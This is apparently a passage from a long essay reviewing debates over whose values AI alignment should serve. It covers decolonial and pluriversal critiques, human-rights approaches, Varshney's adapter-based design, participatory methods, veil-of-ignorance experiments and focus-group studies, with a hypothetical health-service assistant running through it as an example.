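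He also predicts that alignment will become harder as systems grow more general and reach more kinds of people. He suggests that DeepMind's AlphaFold was comparatively easy to align because its designers could state its narrow goal precisely. Leike and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that more capable agents might be easier to align because they would already have learned concepts such as fairness. Both could be right, because a model that has learned what fairness means to landlords and to tenants needs less training on either view, but someone still has to specify which group it should obey when they disagree.

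*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google Research and Google DeepMind, provides evidence that technical papers seldom address this question. Of the 94 alignment papers it examines, 79 per cent neither define nor describe values, and 91 per cent do not say which group's values they mean. It quotes Leike and colleagues' claim to be agnostic as an example. It also finds that 87 per cent use some form of utility maximisation, which supports Gabriel's suspicion about the methods.

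That last figure is less surprising given how the researchers chose their sample. They began with four well-known papers, including early work on training with human feedback, and selected from the papers that cited those four. Work that builds on human feedback tends to maximise a reward. The annotators also disagreed fairly often, and their agreement on whether a paper defined values was about 75 per cent. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but too many papers fail to specify whose values are at stake for sorting errors to explain it. One exception in the sample, a paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, states that it aligned the model with a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

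Technical researchers can accept much of this. Christiano's definition already names an operator, and Leike and colleagues acknowledge that they are considering a single user. Their best reply is that the same techniques could serve a different operator. Shah and colleagues argue that techniques for aligning models with any chosen target would help governments too, because regulators could then require a model to meet standards that are hard to state precisely. The tribunal in the landlord's case needs this ability. LaCroix agrees that his account complements technical work rather than replacing it.

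The reply works only if somebody other than the company can choose the target. A method may be neutral about what the operator wants, but making the operator's wishes the goal favours whoever operates the system. Commercial incentives also favour the operator. Leike and colleagues want aligned agents to be as cheap and capable as others, so that nobody has a reason to build unaligned ones. A landlord will pay for an assistant that does what he wants, but he has much less reason to pay for one that is also fair to the people he turns away.

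More obedient systems also bring a danger of misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) agree that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse by people more likely. They think some approaches could avoid this trade-off in principle. To reduce the risk of misuse, they recommend robustness, technical controls and especially good governance. If they are right, technical success at alignment is more dangerous when a laboratory puts off deciding who may give the orders.

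The hospital algorithm illustrates the risk of postponing the choice of values, even when the technology is simple. Many such tools were still in use five years after researchers found a better target. Replacing the old values was technically easy by then, but the hospitals and companies that could have done it had already built their programmes around them.

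## Global principles or many moral traditions

The hospital algorithm served health systems in one country, but people in many countries may use the same language model. Its developer has to decide whether the model should follow the same moral principles everywhere. Gabriel looks for principles that could apply in this way, but Mohamed and colleagues suspect that ethics presented as universal is often just the ethics of the dominant culture.

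Mohamed and colleagues favour a "pluriversal" approach, a term they take from decolonial writers such as Walter Mignolo and Arturo Escobar. In a pluriverse, several ways of knowing and living coexist, and none is the standard for judging the rest. Someone who thinks about duty in terms of Ubuntu, for instance, would not have to restate it as a matter of individual rights for a designer to take it seriously. Mohamed and colleagues hope to achieve this through dialogue between cultures and designing for particular places. But they give the idea only a few sentences and do not explain what a designer should do when two traditions contradict each other.

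Scholars of international ethics have taken the idea of pluriversality further. *Decolonizing Global Ethics* contrasts pluriversal ethics with the usual picture of ethics as expertise, in which a philosopher works out what global justice means and then applies it to cases. Pluriversal ethics is concerned instead with how people can learn to live and work with others who disagree with them even about what exists, in a world where some have far more power than others. Dunford (2017), in *Toward a Decolonial Global Ethics*, accepts that moral responsibilities cross borders but rejects universality. He considers two meanings of "pluriversality". The first is whatever emerges from dialogue between cultures, which he warns risks a relativism in which anything goes. The second is a value in itself, which would count against any arrangement that leaves no room for other ways of life.

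Treating pluriversality as a value avoids relativism but makes it a universal principle. It requires every culture, including those that want to convert or conquer their neighbours, to leave room for others. A pluriversalist who accepts this can still object to particular universal principles, but can no longer reject a principle just because it is universal.

### The case for human rights

People support human rights, Gabriel's leading candidate, for different reasons. Some believe that human life is sacred, some see rights as a contract between citizen and state, and others regard them as a proven way to reduce suffering. But Gabriel was cautious about how much human rights could guide a designer. Rights against harm, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but give little guidance on what a system should try to achieve. Rights to goods such as health care would give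 more guidance but have much less support. Human rights doctrine also mainly concerns how states treat individuals, so it does not translate directly into instructions for a chatbot.

He also doubted that the many published codes of AI ethics already amounted to a global consensus. A review of 84 documents had found them converging on five principles, including transparency and fairness. But two people who both want AI to be fair may disagree about whether fairness covers only how a system makes decisions or also who benefits from them. *Lost in Translation* (2026) supports this doubt, finding that people in different settings interpret the same ethical values differently.

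Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) developed the case for rights in more detail in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*. Their co-authors were Gabriel and Timnit Gebru of the research institute DAIR. The four share the decolonial concern about value imposition. Most researchers on fairness in AI work in Western institutions, study Western injustices and use Western data, but their results shape platforms that people use everywhere. They propose that researchers state openly which values guide their work, and choose values with a good claim to support across cultures.

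They describe human rights as moral claims, a body of law, and a social movement. The movement matters to them because someone who claims a right has a different kind of authority from a consumer or a "stakeholder". Civil society groups rely heavily on the language of human rights, but fairness researchers rarely use it. Of 138 papers and abstracts from the field's main conference in 2019 and 2020, only one research paper and two tutorial abstracts engaged with human rights scholarship.

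In a worked example, Prabhakaran and colleagues consider a platform where people post text and the company removes some of it. They first list everyone whose rights are at risk: the people who write posts, those they address, other readers, the people they write about, and the moderators. They leave out the company because it has a stake in the outcome but no human rights at risk. They then match each group with articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If somebody posts a neighbour's medical history, the writer's freedom of expression (Article 19) conflicts with the neighbour's privacy (Article 12). A moderator who reads distressing posts all day has a claim to decent working conditions (Article 23).

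The method doesn't rank these claims, and Prabhakaran and colleagues say that the example is not a blueprint. But designers who use the method must identify who would be worse off under each choice, which people can easily overlook when debating whether a model is "biased".

### Who wrote the rights, and who enforces them

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, when European powers still ruled most of Africa. Western governments have since invoked human rights when it suited them. A decolonial critic can therefore argue that human rights are themselves a colonial imposition, and that building them into AI would repeat it.

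Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that some Western states and organisations have used human rights strategically, and that this history still burdens the doctrine. They point out that the Declaration's drafting committee included representatives from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, and that a larger group of countries, many of them newly independent, contributed to the two covenants that extended it in 1966. Their better argument is that people who had no part in writing the doctrine have since made it their own. Anticolonial movements used rights to resist foreign intervention, Indigenous peoples to claim land, and protesters in the Arab Spring to oppose their own governments.

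This largely answers the charge that rights are foreign to the people they protect, but it answers the complaint about enforcement less well. A company that trains a model to respect free expression also decides, in millions of conversations, what free expression allows. The people affected may support the right and still have no way to challenge the company's interpretation of it.

Other critics object that rights don't adequately cover collective goods or the distribution of wealth. Prabhakaran and colleagues largely concede this, and claim only that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI, not that it is sufficient. They also suggest that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples may suit some cases better. This partly accommodates the pluriversal view, since it lets the relevant rights vary with the people concerned.

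Gabriel argues against relying on local values alone because whoever happened to govern a territory would then acquire the right to decide how AI is used there. Suppose a government that imprisons gay people asks for a model that will search private messages for evidence against them, and most of the country approves. A developer who treats local values as final has no ground for refusing. A pluriversalist can reply that a government is not a tradition, and that every tradition has dissenters whom the government does not speak for. This is true, but the developer then needs a reason to side with the dissenters, who have often supplied one themselves by appealing to human rights.

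### Moral absolutism as a colonial mechanism

The most detailed decolonial account of alignment is *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), by Kush Varshney, a computer scientist at IBM. Varshney calls the 2020 paper by Mohamed, Png and Isaac seminal, but finds that decolonial work on AI had not dealt much with alignment and had concentrated on five other mechanisms, such as surveillance and the extraction of labour and data. He adds a sixth, moral absolutism, in which a powerful company treats its own ethics as universally correct and marginalises other moral thinking. He argues that companies aligning language models repeat what colonial rulers did when they changed the beliefs of the peoples they governed.

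He recalls that other children on an American school bus asked him whether he was Christian or Jewish and, when he said neither, asked whether he was Catholic.

Varshney finds absolutism in three features of current practice. Companies sell access to closed models, so customers cannot retrain them on different values. They start from Western moral theories about which actions or outcomes are universally right. And they require values to be written as explicit instructions, although many societies teach morality through stories, sculpture or dance. He also objects to Anthropic including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the "constitution" of principles it uses to train its model Claude. His one-sentence objection describes the Declaration as a case of moral universalism and open to coloniality, but doesn't address the anticolonial movements that relied on rights.

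Varshney quotes Gabriel's warning about domination and asks what such domination is if not colonialism. But he proposes a different remedy, in which the communities that use a model supply its values.

To make this possible, he borrows three kinds of openness from work on decolonising science. Developers should be able to download and alter the model. Communities, especially marginalised ones, should help create the knowledge that goes into it. The process should also be open to knowledge that Western science has excluded, including values that nobody has written down as commands. He adds that the technology must be affordable, since access to an open model can cost so much that the people who have it cannot use it. He illustrates this with a story from the *Mahābhārata*, an Indian epic. Ekalavya, a tribal youth, teaches himself archery in front of a statue of the royal instructor who refused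 to teach him. When the instructor discovers his skill, he demands Ekalavya's right thumb as a fee.

Varshney finds a suitable moral framework in Hinduism, which has no single founder or authoritative book and has a long history of argument about *dharma*, or right conduct. Hinduism distinguishes common duties (*sādhāraṇa-dharma*), such as telling the truth and not harming living things, from duties that depend on a person's role and circumstances (*viśeṣa-dharma*). A soldier may believe in not harming others and still kill an enemy in battle, and a doctor who believes in honesty may lie to spare a patient a shock.

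His acceptance of common duties brings him closer to Gabriel than his attack on universalism suggests, because both accept that some values are widely shared. He differs in holding that a context-specific duty can override a common one, whereas Gabriel uses shared principles to limit local practices.

### How the system would work

Varshney cites UlizaLlama as an example of what an open model allows. Jacaranda Health made it for East Africa by training Meta's Llama 2 on another 322 million Kiswahili tokens (words or pieces of words), then teaching it to answer questions about health and farming. Varshney's design would let many communities adapt one model in this way, at much lower cost.

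It relies on a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The numbers inside a language model form large tables. Retraining a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns means adjusting a million numbers. LoRA keeps the table unchanged and trains two thin ones, for example 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000. Multiplying them gives a correction the size of the original table, and the system adds the two together when someone uses the model. The community trains only 16,000 numbers, and can remove or replace the correction without damaging the underlying model.

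A community would supply its values, perhaps as stories. Engineers would turn these into training material, produce a correction, or adapter, and add it to an open library where others could revise it. When a user asked something, a program called an orchestrator would read the request and a description of the social context, then choose one adapter or a combination. The orchestrator would be a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options, gets a score for each result, and learns which option scores best in which circumstances.

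Engineers could build much of this, although Varshney acknowledges that nobody had yet worked out how to extract values from metaphor or test a model for harms specific to one context. When critics of his approach point to the oppression of Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, he replies that caste can be separated from Hinduism. He also condemns Hindu nationalists for using decolonial arguments to justify attacks on Muslims. But his design lets communities revise an adapter without giving anyone the authority to reject one. If a dominant caste trained an adapter that advised landlords to turn Dalits away, the library would hold it alongside the others.

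### One request and two communities

Suppose a health service uses this design in a district where two communities have each trained an adapter. The elders of a religious community want a young wife's questions about childbearing referred to her husband's mother. A women's group at the local clinic wants women to get answers directly and in private. A married 20-year-old who belongs to both communities asks the assistant where she can get a contraceptive injection without her family finding out. It can give her the clinic's address or refer her to her mother-in-law.

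If the orchestrator chooses one adapter, its choice depends on how the service describes her. A profile that records her village and religion points to the elders' adapter, while one that records her clinic visits points to the other. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) calls a related problem "ontological flattening", in which designers turn people's contested worlds into fixed technical categories that they treat as neutral. The engineer who sets up the database takes a side before anyone trains an adapter, because keeping one record per patient treats health as a private matter, while keeping one per household treats it as the family's.

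The orchestrator could also apply both adapters at once. This might produce a sensible compromise on tone, but the assistant must still either give her the address or withhold it. It might give her the address and urge her to tell her mother-in-law, which could satisfy neither community.

Varshney deals with conflicts between values in two sentences. He mentions social choice theory and methods that balance several goals, and suggests an algorithm called a duelling bandit. This kind of algorithm has judges compare two options at a time and gradually favours the one that wins more often. Suppose 60 per cent of the judges come from the elders' community and 40 per cent from the women's group, and each group prefers its own adapter. The elders' adapter wins about 60 per cent of the duels. Because the algorithm uses the winner more and more, almost every woman who asks this question will eventually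 be sent to her mother-in-law, even though 40 per cent of the judges preferred the other adapter. If the proportions of judges were reversed, almost every woman would get the address.

The common duties of honesty and non-harm don't settle it either. The elders could say that keeping the address from her spares the family a painful quarrel, much as the doctor's lie spares the patient a shock.

The service could let the woman choose which adapter answers her. This is probably the right solution, but it depends on the principle that an adult may decide for herself about her own body. The elders reject that principle, so a service that adopts it cannot claim to be neutral between the two communities. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that when values are fundamentally opposed, designing AI becomes an unavoidable moral choice.

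The answer is clearer under human rights. The woman's rights to health, privacy and freedom from discrimination all support giving her the address. The elders' freedom of religion protects their right to teach their rule, but it is hard to see how it could entitle them to have a machine keep information from an adult who asks for it. They would still experience the disclosure as value imposition, but the service could at least give them a public reason by appealing to human rights, as women in many countries have done against their own authorities.

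Rights are less helpful where nobody's basic interests are at stake. Suppose a student asks a museum's AI assistant to retell a sacred story that one clan shares with everyone and a neighbouring clan tells only to initiates. The Declaration protects both the student's freedom to seek information and the clans' cultural life. Local custom might offer a better answer, such as sending the student to ask the second clan's elders. This suggests using global principles to protect individuals from serious harm, especially those who can't easily leave their community, and relying more on local traditions for other questions.

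### The patchwork quilt

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, would stop looking for moral agreement altogether. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They compare it to the axiom about parallel lines in geometry, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. The quilt in the title comes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing together many different pieces than like seeing a deep truth more clearly.

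The essay presents its authors' own views, not Google DeepMind's. But the alternative it describes builds on a longer theory from 2024 co-authored by William Isaac, who also co-wrote the decolonial paper.

Leibo and colleagues mainly criticize the idea that AI should follow the wishes humanity would have if it knew more and thought faster. Gabriel doesn't hold that view, but he wants people to live under principles that they can each endorse. Leibo and colleagues think that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise can be enough, even when people obey only from self-interest, habit or fear of punishment. One of their examples is the American federal government's enforcement of school desegregation, which many white Southerners opposed.

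In that case, coercion protected an oppressed group. But colonial governments also kept order among people who had never accepted their rule, so a decolonial critic would not judge a society by its stability alone. Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists, and acknowledge that coexistence often relies on widely shared norms such as the condemnation of war crimes. They regard these norms as practical human inventions, not timeless truths. That distinction may make little difference to a designer who has to decide whether to enforce such a norm.

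They propose giving AI systems more information about their context, letting communities customise them, updating them through continual feedback, and dividing authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. A comedy-writing assistant could then tell a risky joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant, even if both ran on the same model. Communities could customise a system only within "broader societal constraints", and the company providing the underlying model would keep basic safety limits in place.

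This could resolve the dispute at the health service. If national law gives adults confidential access to contraception, the regulator can require the assistant to provide the address, regardless of the elders' adapter. This is more realistic than relying on a bandit algorithm, because someone accountable makes the decision. But if no law covers the matter, the outcome may depend on the model provider's own limits, and the provider may be the kind of company that Varshney calls a metropole. If the law forbids contraception, the woman needs a principle from outside her society, as Gabriel argued.

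An open model would reduce the provider's control. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) favours such models partly because communities can tailor them to their own needs. But Varshney notes that further training can undo a model's existing alignment. The elders could remove a protection for the women as easily as the women's group could remove a foreign company's restrictions.

### Whether values can be put into a machine at all

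In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) uses concepts from anthropology to question whether developers can extract people's values and build them into a system, as most of these proposals assume. She thinks alignment researchers seldom examine three beliefs: that they can infer values from behaviour and turn them into numbers, that the numbers capture what matters, and that precisely defined values make good targets for optimisation.

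She objects to inferring values from behaviour because the same act can have different meanings. A rapid movement of an eyelid may be a twitch, a wink, or a parody of someone else's wink, and an observer has to understand the social setting to know which. Anthropologists call an account that includes this setting "thick description". Timing can also affect what an act means. In many societies, someone who receives a gift should give something in return, but only after a delay, because immediate repayment would turn the gift into a purchase. A system that learned only that people repay gifts would miss why the delay matters.

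Schmer-Galunder draws on James Scott's history of German forestry to discuss optimisation. Eighteenth-century foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth to make the forests more productive and easier to measure. Timber production increased, but the soil deteriorated, disease and storms did more damage, and after several generations the forests began to die. She fears that AI built around one culture's measures of success will do similar damage to human diversity.

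This criticism also applies to the decolonial design. A library of adapters would preserve more variety than a single model, but its orchestrator would still reduce each community's values to whatever earned a high score. A community may take years to decide whether advice about marriage was good, but the advice might be scored within minutes.

Schmer-Galunder admits that anthropologists developed many of their concepts in the service of colonial administration, and she offers "not a roadmap but a reorientation". She wants affected communities to have more authority to interpret their own values. But her examples of other traditions are mostly attractive, such as the Haudenosaunee principle of considering the next seven generations. They don't show how a developer should treat a tradition that harms some of its own members, or what to do when members disagree about what their tradition means.

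Thick description could still improve the health service. An anthropologist might learn that the elders made their rule because the husband's mother traditionally pays for medical care and looks after a wife who falls ill. The clinic could then offer free treatment and follow-up visits, and the elders might drop their objection to private advice. But such fieldwork usually takes one to three years, and the service would need a rule for answering women in the meantime.

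## Who chooses the values, and whether consultation shares power

Someone has to write the health service's rule in the meantime. The managers could consult the young wife, the elders and the women's group and still make the decision themselves. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) ask when such consultation gives people any influence over an AI system. The authors come from both sides of the dispute about universal principles. William Isaac and Shakir Mohamed co-wrote the decolonial paper, and Iason Gabriel made the pluralist case. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, did the work during an internship at DeepMind.

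The researchers favour involving affected people in decisions about a system, but they worry about what companies do in the name of participation. They quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate", starting with "I participate" and ending with "they profit".

### Participation before AI

Historians usually trace participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where researchers wanted employees and their unions to have more control over new technology, wages and the division of tasks. In the same period, large American corporations used participatory design to develop office technology, asking future users to help design the products. This improved the products and saved money, but nothing required that those users benefit.

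An earlier example is British rule in tropical Africa in the 1920s, when colonial governments ruled through local chiefs, a system that the administrator Frederick Lugard had set out in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*. The chiefs' authority made colonial orders look as if they had local consent. A chief might decide how to collect a tax, but not whether his people should pay it. A company that lets a community choose how a chatbot words its refusals, but not what it refuses, offers a similar kind of participation. The comparison is limited because people can ignore a focus group without risking prison, but in both cases it is useful to ask which decisions the participants can change.

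In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, arranged types of participation on a ladder by how much power they give people. The lowest types merely use people, and the highest give them control. She argued that when participation doesn't redistribute power, the powerful can claim that they considered every side even though only some sides benefit.

### Translators, Māori speakers and the Data Cards Playbook

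Birhane and colleagues compare three recent projects, including Masakhane, a community of researchers and volunteers who work on African languages, which most research on machine translation had neglected. More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part. They needed no qualifications, could move between supplying sentences, checking translations and building models, and voted on the agendas of their meetings. They produced 46 benchmarks, or standard tests, mostly for translation from English into 39 African languages. The participants had considerable control over the project, but much less over how the results were used. A company with more computing power could use their work to build a commercial product without giving the community anything in return.

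Māori speakers in New Zealand guarded against this. Over ten days in 2018, they recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, enough to build speech recognition and spelling checkers. They then refused to let companies have the recordings, insisting that any technology built with the data be made by Māori and directly benefit them. Mohamed had recommended open data in his 2018 essay on decolonising AI, but four years later he and his co-authors praised the community for keeping its data closed.

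Their third case is the Data Cards Playbook, a set of activities and templates that Google researchers made to help teams document datasets. More people can examine a dataset and give feedback through the playbook, but their tasks are fixed and they have little chance to discuss what the dataset is for. Birhane and colleagues point out that a well-documented dataset could still be used to train a system that targets refugees.

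The field has no agreed standard for judging such projects, so they suggest considering reciprocity, reflexivity, empowerment and duration. They also list 17 questions for researchers to ask themselves, including whether participants can challenge a product's existence rather than only help improve it, and whether participants can withdraw without harm to themselves or their community. The Māori project does well on both of these questions, while the Playbook does badly on the first.

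### Testing the paid rating of chatbot answers

Suppose a company hires a woman in Nairobi to compare 6,000 pairs of chatbot answers over six weeks. It instructs her to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, criteria she had no part in choosing. According to *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, these criteria became a near-consensus among developers after researchers at Anthropic adopted them in 2021, partly because they were simple and memorable.

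| Test | What it asks | How the rating job does |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Do participants get a fair return, and does influence run both ways? | She earns a wage but has no stake in the product |
| Reflexivity | Can participants question the project's assumptions? | She can report unclear instructions, but not reopen the choice of criteria |
| Empowerment | How far do participants shape the project? | Her choices slightly alter the reward model, within the company's criteria |
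| Duration | Does the relationship last? | Her contract ends before the company releases the chatbot |

Rating work does worst on reflexivity. Companies often check raters by comparing their choices with other people's or with answers the company has already approved. If a rater thinks an answer about marriage is harmful and the instructions imply that it isn't, her objection will look like a mistake. If she keeps objecting, she may lose the work.

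Birhane and colleagues classify annotation as participation meant to improve performance, and warn that it can be piecemeal and extractive. Under a strict definition, it hardly counts as participation, because the rater supplies judgements but takes no part in decisions. Doubling her pay would improve reciprocity but none of the other three. The company could improve those by letting raters elect representatives who can amend the instructions, and by continuing to consult them after the chatbot's release.

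Even elected raters would represent only raters. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by private companies cannot replace democratic politics. In a democracy, citizens have a right to decide how they are governed, and officials must answer to them. A company that consults the public can choose whom to invite, what to ask and whether to act on the answers. If a police force wants an AI system to choose whom to search, a legislature should decide whether to allow it, even if the developer has held focus groups.

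The argument still leaves many questions to consultation, since parliaments won't legislate on details such as how a chatbot should speak to a grieving widow. But consultation will often miss the people who most need a say. Birhane and colleagues note that the worst-off tend to lack the time, literacy or contacts to take part, and that the word "community" can hide inequalities of power within a group. In the health service's district, for example, a meeting with "the community" might easily include only the elders.

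### Choosing a principle without knowing who benefits

Another way to keep powerful people from writing rules in their own favour is to have them choose the rules without knowing which ones would benefit them. Gabriel had proposed using this approach, known as the veil of ignorance, to choose principles for AI. Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested it in five online experiments with people living in Britain.

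Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees for a cash bonus. The four had separate fields, some with many more trees than others. An AI assistant would help, and the participant chose the principle it followed. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the richer fields, or collect them for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field was theirs before they chose, while others chose behind the veil, without knowing. The other three players were computer programs, although participants in four of the experiments believed they were playing with people.

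In the first experiment, with 239 people, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, though this estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). In the two larger experiments, with about 890 people each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If half of the people who know their field choose to help the worst-off, a ratio of 2.6 means that about 72 per cent would do so behind the veil.

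Weidinger and colleagues then assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a rich field and stood to lose by repeating that choice. In the second experiment, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated it anyway, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. The veil made no such difference to people who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a poor field. Of these, 29 per cent repeated their choice if they had made it behind the veil, and 33 per cent if they had known their field. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by repeating their choice.

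Participants' explanations suggest they were thinking more about fairness than about protecting themselves from bad luck. In the first experiment, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent and their political outlook for even less. But people gave their reasons after choosing, and may have cited fairness because it sounds good.

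These results are good evidence that the veil can lead people to choose a less self-serving principle, and that they are still willing to defend it when it no longer benefits them. That matters for legitimacy because a rule that people support only while it benefits them will not last. But the experiments can't show that anyone has authorised a principle for a real system. Participants also had only two options, whereas earlier studies by other researchers found support for a mixture, in which everyone gets a guaranteed minimum and the group then maximises the total. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixtures and repeating the experiments in other countries.

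In the fifth experiment, they replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only bar charts to show who would get what. The veil no longer had a statistically significant effect. The analysis included only 196 people, so it could have missed a real effect, but the result suggests that the words "most disadvantaged" may have contributed to the veil's effect in the earlier experiments. Whoever writes the options may therefore influence which principle people choose.

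A decolonial critic would also notice that the poor field was poor by chance, not because someone had taken its trees for the rich one. If someone had, the player in the poor field might reasonably ask for the trees back, but neither principle on offer would have provided for their return.

### What community groups wanted from a chatbot

In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues took the opposite approach, recruiting people because of their position in society. All the authors, including Mohamed, Gabriel and Isaac, worked at Google DeepMind. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latina or Latino participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each group met separately for 90 minutes, and each person received $150.

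The researchers first asked four experts on online abuse to list the kinds of harmful language each group faces. They used these lists to prompt a DeepMind language model to generate conversations between a user and a chatbot, and picked ambiguous ones for the participants to rate and discuss. In one, a chatbot tells a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that he can no longer get a scholarship because, after five years in industry, he isn't "underprivileged" anymore. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't judge this and sent him to someone who could.

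Two of the researchers turned such comments into rules, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected what people had said. The researchers then sorted the 38 rules by subject and compared them with the published rules for the chatbots Sparrow (DeepMind), Claude (Anthropic) and Llama 2 (Meta). In the table below, a rule may count under more than one subject.

| | Focus groups | Sparrow | Claude | Llama 2 |
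|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 38 | 23 | 57 | 11 |
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 37.5% | 30.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 16.7% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Humility | 12.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 0% |

The participants wanted a chatbot that gave its sources, didn't guess who they were and didn't treat one culture as normal. Some requests were specific to a group. Latina and Latino participants asked that the chatbot never call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants asked that it not infer race from skin colour.

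The contrast with the developers is probably weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers had left out the most toxic conversations, partly to spare the participants, so people had less reason to ask for a ban on threats or abuse. The categories also overlap. A rule against prejudice counted as impartiality, while freedom from discrimination counted as respect for rights, so the focus groups' score of zero on respect for rights doesn't show that these communities cared less about their rights.

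Still, the participants noticed problems that a list of prohibitions would miss. The scholarship answer contains no insult, but it could discourage a student from applying. A developer who wants to know where a chatbot will hurt or mislead people has good reason to ask them, and 44 thoughtful participants can reveal a problem that a survey of thousands misses.

Participants in a consultation can't authorise a rule on behalf of everyone else. Bergman and colleagues accept that their process was neither fully deliberative, because the groups did not have to agree, nor fully participatory, because participants did not propose the rules or control the study. They leave open what to do when communities want incompatible things. Their legal and human rights experts also found tensions with some of the rules. Bergman and colleagues think deferring to experts may sometimes be necessary, but the participants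 were no longer involved and so could not decide when.

Neither the tree-harvesting experiments nor the focus groups led to any reported change in a Google model or policy. Bergman and colleagues leave training a model on their rules to future work. They cite a 2023 Anthropic experiment that trained a language model on principles gathered from the public, so this is technically possible. But a company has no obligation to train a model on what people tell it they want, and the people it consults cannot make it do so.

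### Replacing the participants with a model

Consultation is slow and costs money, so some researchers have proposed asking a language model what people would say. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 such proposals, 13 of them research papers and three commercial products. Fourteen listed greater speed as a benefit and eight listed lower costs, with one estimating that a model was about thirty times cheaper than workers on Mechanical Turk. Eight were intended to add demographic diversity by having the model play women, ethnic minorities or other groups, and six to protect people from harm. Ten of the 16 broadly favoured the idea and one was broadly critical.

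Agnew and colleagues, who include Mohamed, describe several faults in the models of 2023, such as inventing facts and flattening minority opinions into stereotypes, but expect that better models may overcome them. Their main objection would apply even to a perfect imitation of a participant. Participation is supposed to represent people's interests and give them some power, and a simulated participant can't use power on anyone's behalf by withholding data, demanding better terms or telling a newspaper what the company is doing. They also argue that a researcher understands participants partly by imagining herself in their place, which she can't safely do with a model.

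Better technology would not answer this objection. Even if a pollster could predict an election to within a tenth of a per cent, people would still need to vote, because voting is how they remove a government. If a company had used a model trained on recordings of Māori speakers in place of the Māori themselves, it could have kept prompting the model for permission to use those recordings until the model produced a yes.

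The argument that replacing people with models protects them is harder to dismiss. One proposal in the review uses a model to judge whether another model's answers are harmful, which spares human raters from reading or provoking abuse. Raters might well be glad to lose that part of the job, but Agnew and colleagues suggest letting participants decide whether a model should stand in for them. Participants would also help set the project's agenda and keep checking that the model represents them properly.

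### Countries at the table

Governments and civil society groups face the same problem when they negotiate over AI. Marie-Therese Png, second author of the decolonial paper, examines it in her work on the Global South, a loose term for poorer countries and for people the world economy has marginalised. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) describes a "paradox of participation", in which international bodies include more people while the harm continues and the same institutions set the agenda. Png cites an estimate that 58 per cent of AI policy frameworks come from Europe and North America and 1.4 per cent from Africa.

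She does not think more seats would be enough. She wants people from the Global South to challenge procedures that exclude them, to be recognised as experts on how risks appear locally, and to offer other models of governance, including cooperation among their own countries. She also rejects the idea that these countries are passive. They provide data, minerals and much of the annotation work, and AI companies would struggle without them.

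That dependence could give them leverage, as control of the recordings did for the Māori. But if Kenya alone demanded better terms for raters, a company could hire in another country. Governments could make that harder by working together, although Png admits that differences in their political systems and interests limit such cooperation. More recent evidence supports her diagnosis. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* draws on a series of meetings with more than 500 participants. It concludes that corporate and government interests from the Global North have captured the international AI summits, from Bletchley in 2023 to Paris in 2025, and that civil society from the Global South still has a largely symbolic role.

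### Can employees give away a company's power?

"Power to the People?" had seven authors, six of whom worked for DeepMind or Google and one of whom was a DeepMind intern. A sceptic can fairly ask what they can do about a corporation's power when it pays their salaries. The decolonial paper of 2020 carried a disclaimer that its opinions were the authors' own, which left them free to criticise but did not commit their employer to anything.

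An argument isn't wrong because of who pays its author, and Birhane and colleagues criticize companies harshly. They warn that corporations may use the results of grassroots projects to increase their profits and become the accepted authorities on African languages. They also expect new AI products to rely increasingly on participation to support claims that the products are safe and legitimate. But they keep the criticism general and don't name a decision that Google or DeepMind should hand over, or say who should receive it.

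Google's staff have sometimes changed its policy through protest. In 2018, after thousands of them objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, the company decided not to renew it and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons work, and staff had no power to stop it.

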